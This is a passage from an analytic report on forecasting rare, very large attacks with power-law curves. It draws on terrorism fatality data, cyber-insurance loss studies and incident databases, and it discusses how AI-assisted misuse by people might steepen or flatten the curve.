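The exponent a sets how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger. An attack ten times as large is 5 times as rare if a = 0.7, 10 times if a = 1, and 32 times if a = 1.5. The table gives the number of very large attacks to expect if criminals carry out 1,000 attacks a year that each do at least $1 million of damage.

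| a | Attacks a year above $1 billion | Attacks a year above $100 billion | Average wait for one above $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 0.3 | 3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.00003 | About 30,000 years |

All three rows start from the same 1,000 attacks, but the expected number above $100 billion differs by a factor of 10,000.

The exponent a also determines which attacks do most of the damage. If a = 1, attacks of $1 million to $10 million do as much damage in the long run as attacks of $10 billion to $100 billion. If a = 0.7, each tenfold range does twice as much damage as the one below it, so rare, very large attacks do most of the damage. If a is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average, and the average recorded loss keeps rising as the record grows longer, because sooner or later a single attack does more damage than all the earlier ones combined.

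Small attacks help because there are enough of them to estimate a precisely. If the true value is 1, a sample of 100 attacks gives a range of about 0.8 to 1.2, which puts the forecast number of attacks above $100 billion between 0.1 and 0.001 per year. With 10,000 attacks, the range shrinks to 0.98 to 1.02, and the forecasts at its two ends differ by a factor of only 1.6. Large attacks are too rare to give such a precise estimate on their own. But the forecast is this precise only if the formula also holds for the largest attacks.

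### Terrorist attacks

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, tested the formula on a database of attacks worldwide from 1968 to June 2006. It included 9,101 fatal attacks, which killed about four people on average. The deadliest, at New York's World Trade Center in 2001, killed 2,749. Attacks that killed at least 12 people fitted a power law with a = 1.38. (The paper gives 2.38 because its exponent describes the chance of an exact size, which makes it one higher than a.) They concluded that the largest attacks follow the same pattern as the rest.

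Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, then asked how likely an attack as deadly as the one in New York had been. They used 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, leaving out the New York attack so that it would not influence the answer. Of these, 994 killed at least ten people, and for those attacks the exponent a was about 1.4. The chance that an attack in this group kills at least 2,749 people, the New York toll, is (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about 0.0004. The expected number among 994 attacks is therefore 0.38, which gives a 32 per cent chance of at least one.

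The full method, which refits the curve to thousands of random resamples of the data, gave a probability of 30 per cent. Two other heavy-tailed curves that fall faster fitted the data about equally well and gave 19 and 11 per cent. The next deadliest attack killed about 500 people, so the estimates differ this much even though the curves were extended to less than six times that toll. A forecast of a catastrophe from AI misuse would have to extend them much further, and the gap between the curves grows with the distance.

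Including the smallest attacks made the estimate worse. When Clauset and Woodard applied the same exponent to every deadly attack, even those with a single victim, the estimate fell to 18 per cent. The resulting curve implied that 4 per cent of attacks would kill ten or more people, but 7.5 per cent did. They therefore based their main estimates only on larger attacks.

Using a second database, with a broader definition of terrorism, raised the estimate to 53 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 12 to 85. Even intervals this wide may be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested the method on artificial data with known probabilities. In two of their six set-ups, the 90 per cent intervals contained the true probability only 64 and 71 per cent of the time.

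### Cyber losses

Researchers who study cyber losses mostly find that a is below 1. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) finds this in most cases across three databases of incidents at companies and public bodies. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) suggests a value below 0.5. However, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), which uses complaints to the French police, finds a finite average loss, so a must be above 1.

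The lowest values of a cannot hold for very large attacks. In the example of 1,000 attacks a year, a = 0.5 would produce about three attacks above $100 billion every year, and nobody has recorded one. Unless attacks above $1 million are much rarer than in the example, the curve must get steeper somewhere. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) shows this pattern in its data, where 5 per cent of losses exceed $10 million, 1.4 per cent exceed $100 million and 0.17 per cent exceed $1 billion. These figures imply that a is 0.55 between $10 million and $100 million, and 0.92 between $100 million and $1 billion. Using 0.55 for both ranges would have predicted more than twice as many losses above $1 billion as there were.

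*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to link small and large events. They used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for incidents that hit at least two organizations, and found more than 150, plus four that had cost $1 billion or more. They measured size by the number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year, because insurance payments don't show the full loss. The four costliest events were all among the ten with the most victims, which supports using victim counts in place of losses, although one ranked only seventh.

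The best fit was a = 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. The largest event in the data was the 2023 attack on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event of that size happens about every 4 years on average, one ten times as large every 28 years, and one 100 times as large, which they estimate would cost about $200 billion, every 206 years.

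The last figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years. It also understates the danger their results imply, because it is an average of waiting times. Suppose two curves fit equally well, and one implies a wait of 20 years and the other 400. The average wait is 210 years, but the yearly chances are 5 per cent and 0.25 per cent, which average 2.6 per cent, or about once in 38 years. Likewise, the average yearly chance of a $200 billion event across their fitted curves must be higher than 1 in 206.

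Their data also did not rule out curves that fall faster for the largest events. They kept the power law because they wanted a worst case, and a $200 billion event would be rarer under the other curves.

### Which harms could share a curve?

One of the four most costly events in the insurance data was the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which came from a faulty software update. It was not an attack, but it spread through a product that many companies used, much as an attack on a shared supplier does. Harms follow the same curve because they share a mechanism, whether or not anyone intended them. AI misuse is defined by intent, so there is no particular reason to expect all of it to follow one curve.

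Worms, attacks on shared suppliers and accidental outages could plausibly share one curve of frequency against size, since the size of each depends mostly on how many organizations are linked. Frauds on individuals could share another, but the victims' savings would limit the largest losses on it. The $25 million theft from Arup belongs with frauds on companies, which have much more to steal. Fake intimate images and influence operations have no agreed measure of size, so nobody can draw a curve for them.

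The number of frauds can't show how likely a large pathogen attack is, because a swindler has to deceive each victim, while a germ spreads without further effort from the attacker. Even within terrorism, Clauset and colleagues found that a varied by weapon. Counting injuries as well as deaths, it was about 1.4 for firearms and 1.5 for explosives, but only 0.5 for chemical and biological weapons. The last figure is based on 19 attacks, and they note that the casualty count for the largest was too high.

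The general terrorism curve may greatly understate the risk of an epidemic. With 994 attacks in 40 years and a = 1.4, the curve gives a yearly chance of about 0.006 per cent for an attack that kills 100,000 people. The median expert in the epidemic study described earlier put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic of that size at 0.3 per cent, about 50 times as high. "Human-caused" is broader than "terrorist", and the experts could be wrong, but data on thousands of shootings and bombings are no basis for correcting their estimate.

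### Ceilings and defenders

A power law has no maximum. With 1,000 attacks a year and a = 0.7, a single attack would destroy $63 trillion, half the world's yearly output, about once every 290 years. Something would probably limit the damage long before it reached that size. Johansmeyer, a researcher on cyber insurance, argues that cyber losses have a natural limit because people can reverse much of the damage.

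Small attacks can't show where a ceiling on harm lies, because a curve that stops at $10 billion fits a record of smaller attacks just as well as a curve that continues past it.

Defenders also react while an attack is under way. Henderson and colleagues note that companies switched off their own computers as news of NotPetya spread. They compare this with the Covid pandemic, when forecasts did better if they accounted for people changing their behavior. Such reactions make the largest attacks rarer than a simple extrapolation from smaller ones implies, unless an attack spreads before defenders hear about it.

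### What incident databases leave out

The number of reported incidents in a database does not show how likely a very large one is. To estimate *a*, researchers need the size of each incident, which they rarely have. In the largest database that Eling and colleagues used, only 5,789 of 111,253 incidents had a known financial loss.

Missing reports can change the answer a great deal. Suppose the true value of a is 1, so that ten of the 1,000 attacks a year do more than $100 million of damage. If victims report all ten but only 250 attacks in total, a appears to be 0.7, and the estimated number of attacks above $100 billion is about eight times too high. Eling and colleagues looked for this kind of bias by comparing American incidents before and after states began requiring companies to disclose data breaches. They found no clear sign of it, though few of the incidents had a recorded loss to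 compare.

Changes in what a database covers can have a similar effect. The terrorism database contained mostly international attacks until 1998, when its managers began adding many more domestic ones. The estimated a then rose from about 1 to about 1.5. In the cyber example, the same shift would reduce the estimated frequency of attacks above $100 billion by a factor of 300.

A rise in the number of attacks also doesn't show whether very large ones are becoming more common. Eling and colleagues found that the number of malicious cyber incidents had grown exponentially for two decades without a significant change in their typical severity. If a stays the same while attacks multiply by five, the number of very large ones should too. But Clauset and colleagues found that minor terrorist attacks had become more common while major ones had not. The jump in Japanese breach reports in October 2026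 could fit either pattern.

There have been few biological attacks to learn from. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that the lack of recent attacks at least sets an upper limit on the risk, but that limit is high. Even after 25 years without an attack, the upper limit on the yearly chance of one would be about 11 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### If AI changes the curve

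Every estimate of this kind assumes that the future will resemble the past. Gentry White (2013), in another reply to Clauset and Woodard, uses assassinations of American presidents to show how this assumption can fail. In 1864 no president had been assassinated, so a forecast based on past cases would have put the expected number over the next 40 years at zero. Three were assassinated by 1901. A forecast made in 1902 from the previous 40 years would have put the expected number for the twentieth century at five, but only one president was assassinated in that century.

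Cyberattacks may already have gone through such a change. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 events since 1998 that cost at least $800 million. Ten cost more than $10 billion in 2025 prices, and seven of those happened between 2000 and 2004. At that rate, the next 20 years would have brought 28 more, but there were only three. Better security, which made large worms too difficult for most lone hackers, probably explains part of the fall.

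Part of it may not be real, because the early figures are unreliable. Many come from one firm, mi2g, which critics accused of spreading fear. Johansmeyer's list puts the damage from the 2004 MyDoom worm at $73 billion, while Halstead and Righetti consider the $10 billion NotPetya attack plausibly the most damaging ever. This disagreement is serious because any estimate of the tail depends most on the few largest events.

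AI could change the exponent as well as reverse the improvement in security. In a deliberately simple model by Clauset and colleagues, more planning makes a terrorist attack deadlier but also gives the authorities more time to stop it. Suppose that each month of planning doubles the deaths an attack would cause, and that 38 per cent of plots survive each month. An attack twice as deadly is then 2.6 times as rare, so the exponent, a, is 1.4. If AI let plotters do a month's planning in half the time, about 62 per cent of plots would survive each doubling, and a would fall to 0.7. Among 994 attacks that killed at least ten people, the expected number at least as deadly as the one in New York would rise from 0.4 to about 20.

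Small attacks would reveal a change like that fairly quickly. When a = 1.4, about 4 in every 100 attacks that kill at least ten people kill at least 100. When a = 0.7, about 20 do. Researchers could see the difference after a hundred or so such attacks, without waiting for a very large one. But if AI helped only with the most destructive weapons, small attacks would look the same as before, and researchers would see no change until the first large attack happened.
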